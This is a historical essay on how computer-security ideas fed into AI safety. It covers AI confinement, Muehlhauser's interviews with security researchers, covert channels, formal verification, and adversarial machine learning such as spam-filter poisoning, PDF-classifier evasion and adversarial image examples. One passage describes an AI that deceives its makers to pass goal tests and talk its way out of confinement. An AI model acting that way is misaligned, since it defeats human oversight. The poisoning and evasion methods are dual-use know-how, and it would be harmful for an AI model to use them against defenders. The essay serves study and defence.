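Yampolskiy also applied Lampson's confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking information, to the question of whether people could contain a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's informal wagers of 2002 had already raised doubts that they could, though Yampolskiy later wished Yudkowsky had published enough for others to repeat the wagers. Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that confinement was a stopgap that might fail against a superintelligence but could be useful before one existed. Yampolskiy still thought so in 2018, when he compared confinement to the isolated machines on which researchers study computer viruses.

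In 2013 a LessWrong user noticed that Yampolskiy seriously discussed confining a hostile superintelligence, which MIRI seemed to think hopeless, and asked whether the two sides had talked about it. Someone replied that nearly everyone at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford thought confinement was a good thing, even if many thought it was not enough on its own. Another answer, which cited the common sense of "any specialist in computer security", was that researchers should design an AI they would trust with an open internet connection, but keep it, during development, in the box they would use for an AI they did not trust.

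This answer is based on *defence in depth*, which means protecting something with several layers so that it stays safe when one fails. A company might keep its payroll file behind a firewall, require a password to open it and encrypt the disk. A burglar who steals the disk still cannot read the file. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this to nuclear plants, which have control rods to slow the reaction and emergency cooling in case the core overheats anyway.

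Layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. If each of two layers fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if a single cause, such as a payroll clerk who sells the file, also defeats both layers 1 time in 500, the combined risk is about twenty times as high. Strengthening either layer against other causes will hardly reduce that risk. Coral's seven keys in seven hiding places had this weakness.

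One participant objected that the proposal contradicted MIRI's own advice to abandon an AI design that needed patching. The participant argued that nobody should start building until either the AI's goals or the box was provably secure, and that the other would then be unnecessary. The reply was that "Redundancy isn't a design failure or a 'patch'."

The answer is right that a second layer differs from a patch, because it guards against holes that nobody has found yet. A proof about an AI would not end doubt either, because it would rest on assumptions about the AI's hardware and what its goals mean, and one of them might be false. But the objector had a point that a laboratory with a good box may be tempted to run an AI it would otherwise have scrapped. Extra layers can also do harm directly. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that security patches often introduce new loopholes,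 and that two safe systems may be unsafe when combined.

Whether an AI's goals and its confinement would fail independently depends on how capable the AI is. With a weak system they mostly would, since a mistake in its goals has little to do with a bug in the software that confines it. But an AI able to deceive its makers might pass their tests of its goals and then persuade them that it no longer needs to be confined, so the same ability would defeat both safeguards. This is roughly why Yampolskiy and MIRI, who disagreed less than the LessWrong user supposed, both regarded confinement as an aid during development and wanted to rely on the AI's goals for safety later.

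### Studying malicious AI

In 2016, Yampolskiy made his most distinctive borrowing from security, where researchers regularly publish *exploits*, which are working methods of attack, along with ways to block them. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy (2016) wrote that he thought this exchange kept attackers and defenders in balance, and that AI safety had nothing like it. Researchers had written hundreds of papers on how to make machines safe, but he and Federico Pistono believed they were the first to publish on how someone might make a malevolent one.

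Yampolskiy divided the causes of dangerous AI into deliberate malice, design mistakes and the influence of a system's surroundings. He thought malice the most dangerous, because a person who builds a harmful machine on purpose can include all the other kinds of failure. His possible culprits included armies, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults, and AI safety researchers who might build a dangerous system to justify their funding.

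The list covers a good part of a threat model, the attackers and what they want, but includes little about what each could do. A cult that wants to end the world and a company that wants a monopoly would both be dangerous with a superintelligence, but the company has far more money and computers to build one. Still, Yampolskiy had found a real gap. Even if MIRI had discovered how to give an AI good goals, nobody would have been obliged to use the method. Closing that gap might take something as drastic as Dai's answer, a Friendly AI that takes over the world first.

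The analogy with exploits is weaker. Publishing an attack on a web browser helps because the browser's maker can fix the flaw and users can install the fix. Nobody could patch an AGI that did not exist yet, so a published design for a malevolent one would help defenders less, and it would give someone who wanted to build it a place to start.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, published that October, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) collected reported failures of AI systems and predicted that such failures would become more frequent and more serious. (M. S. Spellchecker, listed at Microsoft, appears to be a joke about Microsoft Word's spellchecker.) They thought AI safety could learn from cybersecurity. They considered failures of narrow AI about as serious as ordinary security failures, but thought failures of general AI would be different in kind because recovery might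 be impossible.

### Who cited him

The recent papers that cite Yampolskiy are mostly about AI risk. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several of his works, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast AI might improve. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites his article on whether people could control a superintelligent AI, along with papers on obedient robots and safe exploration by learning machines.

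A few reference lists cannot show that security researchers ignored him, and a full count might find citations in their journals. But his co-authors on general AI safety, Fox and Sotala, also came from the MIRI side. His clearest link to a security venue is his own paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*. He seems to have been much more successful at bringing security ideas to people worried about AI than at getting security researchers to share that worry.

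### From a hard problem to an impossible one

The 2022 article argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI. In a 2021 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness*, Yampolskiy said he began with "a lot of belief that it can be done", but changed his mind as one part of the solution after another turned out to be impossible or very unlikely to work.

He explained this with a range of designs. The machine at one end does exactly what it is told, so an order to cure cancer might lead it to kill everyone who could get cancer. The machine at the other end is an ideal adviser that knows what is good for people and acts without asking. It may make them happy, but they are no longer in control and may be unable to change their minds. The machines in between consult people, but a machine that knows more than they do can steer the consultation. He said that in every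 case people are "either unsafe or not in control".

This is a strong argument against complete control, but people rarely have complete control of anything that matters to them. Yampolskiy pointed out that no voting system gives everyone what they want, yet countries hold elections and often get tolerable governments. To show that superintelligence will be a disaster, he also has to argue that partial control would not be good enough. His best reason for thinking so is that the control has to last. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, classes him as a pessimist and reports that he compared permanent control to a "perpetual safety machine", an analogy with the perpetual motion machines that physics rules out.

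In October 2026 he was still at Louisville and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century at 99.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). He had given the same figure in 2024, and it is far above most other estimates. His reason was that no AI system has been completely reliable. That alone does not justify 99.9 percent, because nearly all failures of AI systems have been survivable.

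The figure looks less strange if the risk never goes away, since a constant 6.7 percent chance of extinction each year adds up to 99.9 percent over a hundred years. If the chance starts at 6.7 percent but halves every year, the total is only about 13 percent. The total therefore depends heavily on whether people get better at safety faster than AI gets more dangerous. The optimists in *Why They Disagree* expect they will and compare AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades without a general theory of safety. As with Akman's rockets, that worked because engineers could try again after a failure.

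## Luke Muehlhauser's interviews with security researchers

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, began publishing interviews with specialists in security and software verification on MIRI's website in 2013. In 2015 he continued for the Open Philanthropy Project, which looked for causes that donors should support. The interviews covered many subjects besides security. MIRI (2014) announced nine new interviews in a single update that April, including one with the physicist Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe.

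Muehlhauser most wanted historical examples from the security researchers. He asked whether anyone had ever foreseen a security problem one or two decades ahead and started work early because each part of the solution would have to build on the one before. When work must be done in sequence, hiring more people later does not make up for a late start. MIRI wanted to study the safety of machines that nobody yet knew how to build, and a natural objection was that this work could wait.

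Muehlhauser seldom brought up superintelligence. He did not ask Roger Schell or Jonathan Millen, two of the most experienced people he interviewed, about AI, so their interviews do not show what they thought of it. According to a summary MIRI published, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI, told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that he would present AI safety as a matter of avoiding unacceptable errors in autonomous software. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar version, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited by it.

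### Roger Schell on multilevel security

Schell had spent 22 years in the military and 28 in industry before he became a professor at the University of Southern California. Some call him the father of the Orange Book, the American government's criteria for evaluating secure computers. Muehlhauser asked Schell his question in June 2014, in *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, and suggested that Lampson's confinement problem might be an example. Schell answered "a definite yes", but dated the start of the work several years earlier.

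In the late 1960s the usual way to secure a computer was "penetrate and patch", in which testers broke in and programmers fixed the holes they had used. Its failure helped prompt the Ware Report of 1970, which described the problem clearly but did not solve it. In 1972 the Anderson Panel defined the *reference monitor*, a part of the system that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. The panel also planned a programme for developing and evaluating security kernels, the core software that would do the checking. Schell was describing his own work here, since in Yost (2012), *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D.*, he discusses how he formulated the ideas of the reference monitor and the security kernel.

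The military wanted this for multilevel security, and in 1973 D. E. Bell and L. J. LaPadula described mathematically what a multilevel system should enforce. Their model has two main rules:

- A program may not read data above its own level.
- A program may not write data to a level below its own.

The ban on writing downwards is less obvious, but it prevents a *Trojan horse*, a program with a hidden harmful purpose, from leaking secrets. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a game that somebody has tampered with. The game has the officer's clearance, so it can read secret war plans, but the kernel stops it from copying them into a file that an uncleared clerk can open.

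Lampson named the confinement problem in the same year. Schell credited him with the term and "a bit of a taxonomy", but thought the military had already stated the problem, because the need to protect secret data on a shared machine was "essentially equivalent" to it. By 1973 the Anderson programme was well under way, and the people running it expected it to take a decade or two.

Schell was right about the goal, but people who shared it could still overlook ways of failing to meet it. Millen, a mathematician at the research organisation MITRE, learned this at a meeting about an experimental kernel. He had just proved "with mathematical exactitude" that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, as he recalled in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. The kernel's designer then explained how a secret program could signal to an uncleared one through the disk quota. The secret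 program either uses up the space or leaves some free. The uncleared program then tries to save a file, and records a one if it fails or a zero if it succeeds. This leaks the secret even though neither program has read upwards or written downwards. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing to an impressionable youngster".

His proof was correct, but it covered access to files, and the leak went through the amount of free disk space. The problem was not unique to disk quotas. On Multicians, a site about the early shared computer system Multics, someone who saw a similar demonstration on that system recalls realising that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

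### Why so little of the work was used

Schell was much less encouraging about whether early work had paid off. He did not expect Muehlhauser to find many examples, and said the few he knew of were "not particularly notable" for producing results that people used when the challenge arrived.

With Multics, General Electric and later Honeywell spent years on the idea of a "computing utility", with security as one of its main attractions, decades before most businesses needed anything like it. The companies got little for their investment. The idea later returned as cloud computing, in Schell's view without much attention to security. Intel also built features modelled on Multics into its x86 processors, including protection rings, which are levels of privilege that keep ordinary programs away from the core of the operating system. These features used up transistors when a chip had few to spare.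 Schell's own operating system, GEMSOS, was one of the few to use them properly, but it was a small company's product and brought Intel little return.

He thought such efforts were rare because companies reward executives less the longer an investment takes to pay off. The American government, for its part, lost its sense of urgency about skilled attackers when the Cold War ended. As a measure of how slowly things had moved, he offered six hard problems that he had listed in 2001:

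1. Verifying that hardware contains no trap doors, which are hidden ways in that somebody built on purpose.
2. Verifying the same about the tools that programmers use, since a corrupt tool can put a trap door into everything it builds.
3. Covert timing channels, such as the program that keeps a machine busy or idle to signal ones and zeros.
4. Covert channels in end-to-end encryption, where a program might signal through the length or timing of messages that nobody else can read.
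5. Formal methods for showing that source code matches its specification, and that the code the machine runs matches the source.
6. Denial of service attacks, which make a system unusable.

Many of the items on Schell's list had already appeared in the Orange Book more than fifteen years earlier. In 2014 Schell still considered the list reasonable and said he was disappointed in his profession and its sponsors. Only hardware verification, at the top of the list, was producing valuable results. He also wanted researchers to build and share working examples of secure components, such as network storage and handheld devices, because "the devil is in the details".

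Muehlhauser guessed that researchers and funders preferred easy projects and that institutions were bad at long ones. Schell agreed that money was short but put much of the blame on people who did not want strong security. He said the security industry earns billions from flaws in weak products, and he had heard that aerospace companies discouraged reusable solutions because they made money by solving the same problem again for each customer. Some researchers, he said, had fought the Orange Book as a standard because it dampened interest in research. He added that export controls helped kill a very secure product that would have let several operating systems share one machine, which cloud companies now badly need, and that intelligence agencies use security holes to spy.

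Schell had met this kind of resistance early. As a young Air Force officer in the 1960s, he managed software for American air defence and asked the contractor to repeat a test from a couple of months before. The test would not run, even on supposedly the same version of the program. Schell had the master copy locked in safes and kept the combination to himself. A more senior officer warned him that a third of the programmers would quit and that the nation would be at risk. When Schell then ordered that every site get the same program, the contractor objected again. He recalled that supporting each site separately was about 30 percent of the contract.

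This is good evidence that some people profit from bad software, but weaker evidence that they are the reason secure systems lost in the market. Schell had sold secure systems himself, and several of his examples are second-hand. Miller and his co-authors offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require anyone to resist security. They said most customers will not pay even a few percent more for it.

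### Covert channels as a precedent

MIRI took more encouragement from Schell's remarks than he had given. In 2014 it cited covert channels as "one precedent" for early research on AGI and added that Schell "cites a few other success cases". But Schell had offered Multics and the Intel processors as cases in which the results mostly went unused. MIRI mentioned his explanation of why long-term work was uncommon, but not his doubts about its effect.

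*MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* repeated the comparison in March 2015, likening MIRI's theoretical work to "the toy models Butler Lampson used" two decades before anyone observed covert channels in the wild. The post, on the Future of Life Institute's site, carries Nate Soares's name but introduces Muehlhauser as its writer.

The figure of two decades is doubtful. Muehlhauser asked Millen whether this account was right, and Millen answered that "we might never know" when the first real attacks happened. A thief who uses a covert channel leaves the original data in place, so the owner may notice nothing, and a government that does notice will probably classify the attack. Millen's only evidence of attacks before 1999 came from Robert Morris senior, who had been chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center. When someone at a workshop asked whether any malicious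 party had tried such an attack, Morris said "Yes" and would not say more. By his account, the first attack came before 1999, and it could have been as early as the 1970s.

Millen thought security work usually starts from a weakness that already exists, and the uncertainty is how soon somebody will exploit it. One of his examples was an attack on internet connections. Computers number the data they send each other, and an attacker who can guess the next number can pose as a machine the victim trusts. A researcher pointed out this weakness in 1985, but recommendations for changing the standards came only in 1996, after the hacker Kevin Mitnick had exploited it in 1995.

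Lampson's problem also fits this pattern better than it fits MIRI's. Computers already ran programs for several people in 1973, so anyone with an account could have tried the leaks he described. The machines MIRI studied did not exist, so its researchers could not check whether a toy model resembled them.

The work on covert channels succeeded as research. People learned to find, measure and slow the channels, and by 1993 the government had a guide to the subject, written mainly by Gligor (1993) with technical help from Millen. But Millen's history supports Schell on what happened next. Several groups built tools to search for covert channels, and engineers used them only a few times, because the tools worked on formal specifications and "no real programmer liked to write formal specifications". The Orange Book suggested treating a leak of 100 bits per second as high. Millen pointed out that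 hardware channels could carry thousands, and that a user's most valuable secret might be a 512-bit encryption key. Such a key would leak in about five seconds at 100 bits per second, and in less than nine minutes at one bit per second.

In the same article, MIRI also mentioned a better precedent, cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a large quantum computer could break the public-key systems then in use, and NIST had new standards ready before anyone was known to have built such a computer. Shor's algorithm helped because cryptographers knew from it exactly what the attacking machine would be able to do, while nobody had an equivalent description of an AGI.

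### Proofs about real systems

Other interviewees were trying to build secure systems and prove things about them. Gerwin Klein had led the team that verified seL4, the small operating system core that Miller and his co-authors later used as their example of formal security. In 2009 it became the first general-purpose core of its kind with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. It has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million for Linux. It stays small by leaving files, graphics and networking to programs that run outside it, and it controls how those programs communicate.

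Klein told Muehlhauser that his team kept the work manageable by first proving that the code matched a simpler description of what it should do. Years later they proved security properties of that description alone, and those properties automatically held for the code. Proving that programs cannot change data they have no right to change took a twentieth of the original effort. The design of a whole system can save work in a similar way. If only a trusted logger may write to a log file, an engineer can put a small filter in front of the file system that refuses requests from any other program to write to the log, and then prove that the filter works instead of checking every program that can write files.

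All this assumes that engineers plan for verification from the start. Klein thought it unlikely that anyone would verify a comparable program that was not designed for it, though he said this might change in another five to ten years. He did not find the prospect attractive. He had heard somebody call it "post-mortem verification", and asked what people could do about a serious flaw if everything else could no longer be changed.

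When Muehlhauser asked about autonomous machines, Klein suggested giving a drone two controllers. A complex one would fly the drone, and a simple one that engineers can verify would take over if the drone left its safe limits, then land it or send it home. But he said that a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour was by definition impossible to verify as safe, and that people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people. That claim is too strong, because a programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move without predicting any of its moves, and seL4 can restrict a program whose behaviour nobody can predict. The difficulty with a superintelligence is that nobody knows how to specify what it must not do.

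MIRI quoted Klein's remark that whatever makes a system easier for people to think about will help them verify it. It used the remark to argue for basic research on questions such as which starting beliefs an ideal agent should have. Klein had been talking about how engineers should organise real software, so his remark gives little support to that research.

Muehlhauser's interview with Kathleen Fisher appeared on 10 January 2014, according to MIRI. She had joined DARPA in 2011 and ran its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS. She recalled in Iskander (2018), *Professor Kathleen Fisher*, that she had wanted to apply the mathematical methods behind seL4 and a verified compiler more widely. Her researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then used them on an unmanned helicopter. A team of professional attackers tested the vehicles at the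 start and again later. Fisher concluded in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that formal methods could make systems "significantly more secure than current norms". In 2018 she still put the practical limit for these methods at about a hundred thousand lines of code.

HACMS also partly answered a question that bothered Muehlhauser: whether proofs catch bugs that testing would miss. A prominent researcher, whom he did not have permission to name, had told him that she knew of no careful experiment showing that they do. He asked about evidence again in *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014). Millen thought it "unfair" to demand such an experiment, because people build too few security kernels for statistics, and he pointed instead to chip makers, who routinely use automated checking when designing processors. HACMS provided better evidence than this because it compared attacks on the same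 vehicle before and after its software was rewritten. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the proofs from the effect of rewriting the software with great care.

Muehlhauser interviewed Greg Morrisett about SAFE, a project to design a secure computer from scratch, before speaking to another of its designers for *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014). Hritcu explains in *CRASH/SAFE* that the case for starting again was that engineers had traded security for speed decades ago, when hardware was scarce, and those choices were now built into everything. *Preliminary Design of the SAFE Platform*, by DeHon, Karel and colleagues, describes a plan to redesign the hardware, operating system and programming languages together, using formal methods at every step.

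MIRI named HACMS and SAFE as work worth extending but did not take part in it. It chose instead to study what an AGI's specification should contain, partly because far fewer people were working on that.

### Two conversations in August 2015

By the summer of 2015, Muehlhauser was a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, and his question now included AI. He asked which security problems were getting little attention because they did not matter yet, even though they might take decades to solve and become important once AI was much more capable.

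Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered on 4 August. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015), he expected people to hand parts of their security to systems that learn from data instead of following strict rules. Attackers would then find tricks that work on these systems much as social engineering works on people, as when a caller talks an employee into giving up a password. Such weaknesses would be hard to find in advance.

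He recommended adversarial machine learning, which includes training systems on the cases that fool them, and he predicted *fuzzers* for neural networks. A fuzzer feeds a program many artificial inputs to find what makes it fail. A "black box" fuzzer would use only a network's answers, while a "white box" fuzzer would also use the numbers inside the network to search for the worst inputs.

Eckersley was uncertain how anyone would gain confidence in a complex AI. If engineers had to study each system separately, they might need years before they could safely use it, but if some of the work carried over from one system to the next, they might need only months. He also raised the question of monocultures, where everyone uses the same well-defended product, so breaking in is hard but one successful attack works everywhere. He believed that secure systems would need new hardware, because existing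 chips leak information through their timing, power use and radio signals. He singled out the chips that connect mobile phones to the network, which had bugs that let attackers take over a phone remotely.

Steinhardt, who was also a science adviser to Open Philanthropy, spoke to Muehlhauser on 19 August. His main point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) was that computer scientists could prove only that programs met specific, low-level requirements, such as never reading certain data or keeping a number within a range. They had no mathematical tools for stating complicated requirements about the real world. Even the simple requirements failed when attackers used side channels, a problem similar to Millen's disk quota example.

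Steinhardt also thought the most talented people were going into machine learning instead of security. He expected AI to help small groups of criminals control more machines at once. Somebody who hacked a fleet of self-driving cars, for example, could give each car a different task instead of sending them all the same command. AI might also help thieves make sense of stolen personal data and impersonate its owners.

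### Which of Eckersley's forecasts held

His forecast about learned systems has held up best. Users talk chatbots into breaking their rules, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email for an AI agent to follow. The attackers write in ordinary English, so this is closer to social engineering than he probably expected. The fuzzers also arrived, and researchers released DeepXplore, a white-box testing tool for neural networks, within two years of the conversation.

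He was also right that AI systems would run on insecure hardware, because nobody has rebuilt ordinary computers from the ground up. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks on processors in most of the world's computers. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early, and the guesses leave traces that another program can detect by measuring how long memory takes to respond. This is a covert timing channel, the third item on Schell's list, and it resulted from trading security for speed, which Eckersley and the SAFE designers had complained about. In 2023 Google's researchers found flaws in Samsung's phone chips that let an attacker take over the chip knowing only the victim's phone number.

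Eckersley had asked a question about monocultures but made no forecast. In July 2024 a faulty update to a widely used CrowdStrike security product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash was an accident, but it illustrates how far one failure can spread when many organisations use the same defence. His speculation that drones might need something like licence plates also held up, since American regulators now require most drones to broadcast an identification. He had imagined that an armed attack would prompt the demand for this, but no such attack was needed.

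The question about confidence is still open. Companies release new AI models every few months, but without the level of confidence he described. Although this pace resembles the faster of his two timetables, it does not show that anyone has found a general method.

Eckersley returned to Open Philanthropy in May 2016 with his colleague Jeremy Gillula, this time to talk to Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) records an estimate that an AI company would need about ten years to protect its programs from expert thieves. If anything, the estimate was optimistic, since Anthropic still did not aim to stop the most capable state attackers when it tightened the security of its models nine years later.

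### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

The largest change since these interviews is in how much work proofs take. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 500 lines. At that rate a million lines would take 2,000 person-years, which is why nobody tried. Aaron Tomb told MIRI in an interview that DARPA was trying to crowd-source the work in 2014. Galois' *Crowd-sourcing Software Verification* announced the interview.

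In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, working with Theorem, it had used its AI model Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This is largely the post-mortem verification that Klein had thought possible within five to ten years, though it took twelve. His objection to it also applies somewhat less, because the code could be changed. In some cases Claude found bugs and fixed them before writing the proof.

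The seL4 effort proved more than the newer one. The seL4 proof shows that the code meets its specification. One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V chips, a type of processor with an open design. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program that always gives the wrong answer could still pass. However, attackers depend heavily on memory errors such as Heartbleed.

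Millen's advice also looks good in retrospect. He had told Muehlhauser that the tools most worth decades of work were general ones, such as proof checkers, because they would be useful for problems nobody had thought of yet. One of the projects Steinhardt recommended in 2015 was Lean, a proof checker in which AI systems now write long proofs in mathematics and computer science.

People may still not use the new proofs, and Schell's remark has held up so far. DARPA (2025) says formal methods became practical with a HACMS demonstration in 2016 and that its tools can secure nearly all of the military's systems. Yet Shull (2026) quotes a committee that was still directing the secretary of defence to develop a strategy for moving this research into production. Cheap proofs should help show who was right about the cause. If customers were simply unwilling to pay, use should now spread quickly,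 but if Schell was right about vested interests, a lower price will make less difference.

The limit Steinhardt described has not changed much either. The absence of memory errors is the kind of low-level requirement he said people could already verify in 2015, and AI has mainly made verifying it much easier. Claude can prove that a library meets such requirements, but nobody can yet state "Claude pursues what its makers intend" in a form that a proof checker would accept.

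## Security research on machine learning and automated hacking

The adversarial machine learning that Eckersley recommended in 2015 was already about ten years old. It began because security researchers were using machine learning to filter spam, detect network intruders and recognise malicious files. Older intrusion detectors followed expert-written rules and often missed new kinds of attack. A detector that learns from examples might catch some of these, but an attacker can also send it examples to learn from.

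### Three questions about an attack

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted the possible attacks on machine learning systems by three questions, using a network intrusion detector as their example.

- Does the attacker alter the data that the system learns from? If so, the attack is *causative*. If the attacker only studies the system or chooses what to send it, the attack is *exploratory*.
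- Does the attacker want to get something harmful past the system, or to disrupt it? The first is an *integrity* attack. The second is an *availability* attack, which causes so many mistakes that the system becomes useless.
- Does the attacker care about one particular case (*targeted*), or will any success do (*indiscriminate*)?

Most attacks on spam filters were exploratory integrity attacks, in which the spammer changes the message but not the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explained that a spammer trying to get past the learning filter POPFile should add very common words instead of random ones. POPFile's author, John Graham-Cumming, had described a cleverer attack at a spam conference in January 2004. The attacker trains a second filter on the first one's responses, then uses it to find words that let spam through. Mitchell still presented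 the use of AI against AI as speculation at BSidesLV in 2015.

Barreno and colleagues also calculated how much work a causative attack would take against a very simple detector. The detector treats each piece of traffic as a point, draws a sphere of fixed size around the average of the normal points, and raises an alarm at anything outside. It keeps learning from whatever it accepts. An attacker can therefore send traffic that lies just inside the edge, which pulls the average, and the sphere with it, slightly towards the intrusion the attacker has in mind. Suppose the detector starts with *N* normal points and everything after that comes from the attacker. Moving the sphere by *D* times its radius then takes at least

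*N*(e^*D* − 1)

points. If *N* is 1,000, moving it by one radius takes about 1,700 points, and moving it by three takes about 19,000. These figures assume a patient attacker who lets the detector retrain after every point. An attacker who sends everything at once cannot move the sphere by even one full radius, because the new average has to lie between the old one and the edge. The model is harsh on the defender, since a real detector would go on receiving honest traffic during the attack.

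### Poisoning a spam filter

In 2008 the same group tried a causative attack on SpamBayes, a real spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes an attacker who sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The emails are obviously junk, so the filter learns from them as examples of spam and comes to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

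SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before some adjustments, the score is

(share of spam containing the word) ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

Suppose a company has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "tender" appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its spam score is 0. After 101 attack emails that include the word, it appears in about 2 percent of spam and 0.4 percent of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.83. The attack has less effect on common words. If "meeting" appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.16.

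In the experiment, 101 attack emails made up 1 percent of the mail that the filter, SpamBayes, learned from. When they used a vocabulary of 90,000 words from internet newsgroups, they made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate messages. A user who loses that much mail will probably switch the filter off, which is what the spammer wants. The attack was less subtle than the 1 percent figure suggests, because the emails were enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack emails made up 2 percent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

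Their targeted version is more worrying. A dishonest contractor, for example, could try to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending the customer spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff names. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words in the message to be blocked, the filter classified 60 percent of such messages differently.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message, and rejects any message that makes it noticeably worse at sorting mail it already has. In a small trial, this caught all the indiscriminate attack emails and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack, because testing on old mail doesn't show whether the filter will wrongly block a bid that has not arrived yet.

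The maintainers of such filters heard about the work quickly. Mason (2008) sent the abstract to the SpamBayes mailing list that April in a message titled *interesting paper*.

### From malicious files to ostriches

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still called the field "emerging". They added privacy to the taxonomy, since an attacker might work out confidential training data from a system's answers. They also described poisoning a detector for floods of malicious traffic. The attacker adds more junk traffic each week, so the detector learns to treat large swings as normal. Weekly increases of 5 or 15 percent made it ineffective within a few weeks, while increases of 1 percent took much longer but were harder to notice.

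Other researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be harder to evade. In early 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 percent of malicious PDF files past one such classifier, and they suspected that its complexity protected it. Later that year they co-wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which showed that complex classifiers could also be evaded. The attack calculated how each possible small change to a file would affect the classifier's suspicion score, made the change that lowered the score most, and repeated this until the file passed.

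Biggio and colleagues tested classifiers that counted keywords in PDF files, with an attacker who could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to fool a simple classifier. An attacker who could not see inside the classifier did nearly as well by training a copy of it on 100 files. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, but mainly because small edits hardly changed their score, so the search for effective edits had no direction to follow. When the researchers also steered the search towards files that looked harmless, the networks became much easier to fool, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed because of their own limits and not because the networks were secure.

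That December, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), a group mostly from Google and New York University, reported the same weakness in networks that recognise images. The group included Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build the network that won the 2012 image contest. They were trying to understand what such networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it. They made the 2012 network label several different pictures as ostriches with changes that a person could barely see. They called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*, although the paper does not discuss an attacker.

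"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2013) compared random noise with changes found by search. With so much random noise added to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51 percent right. Searched-for changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The experiment showed on a real system what Yudkowsky's character Coral said about software in 2017, that the optimization matters more than having an opponent.

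Some of the altered digits also fooled a second network that had learned from different pictures. The original changes caused errors 6 percent of the time, and stronger changes caused errors 43 percent of the time. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) averaged the answers of twelve networks. The combined answer was still wrong for 91 percent of the digits when the changes were designed to fool all twelve. As with any layered defence, extra networks help little if they all fail for the same reason. The three researchers thought these networks did, because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions.

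### Whether deep-learning researchers overlooked the earlier work

Biggio and Roli (2017) wrote in *Wild Patterns* that adversarial machine learning began in 2004 with work on spam filters, and complained that people dated it from the image experiments of 2014. They thought deep-learning researchers had since been rediscovering things that security researchers already knew.

Szegedy and colleagues cite 13 works, none of them about security, and Goodfellow and his co-authors cite no security research either. But some of the earlier security research had appeared at the main machine learning conferences, including a 2006 paper about attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits. One of those conferences also held a workshop on the subject in 2007.

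Biggio and Roli had a personal interest in the matter, since their history gives their own papers a central place. But Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both image papers, gave them feedback on their timeline and had explained in a talk how the two discoveries came about separately. Biggio's 2013 paper was also only a few months old when Szegedy's appeared, so it would have been easy to miss. The image researchers had also found something new. Security researchers knew that an attacker could fool a classifier, but few would have guessed that invisible changes were enough.

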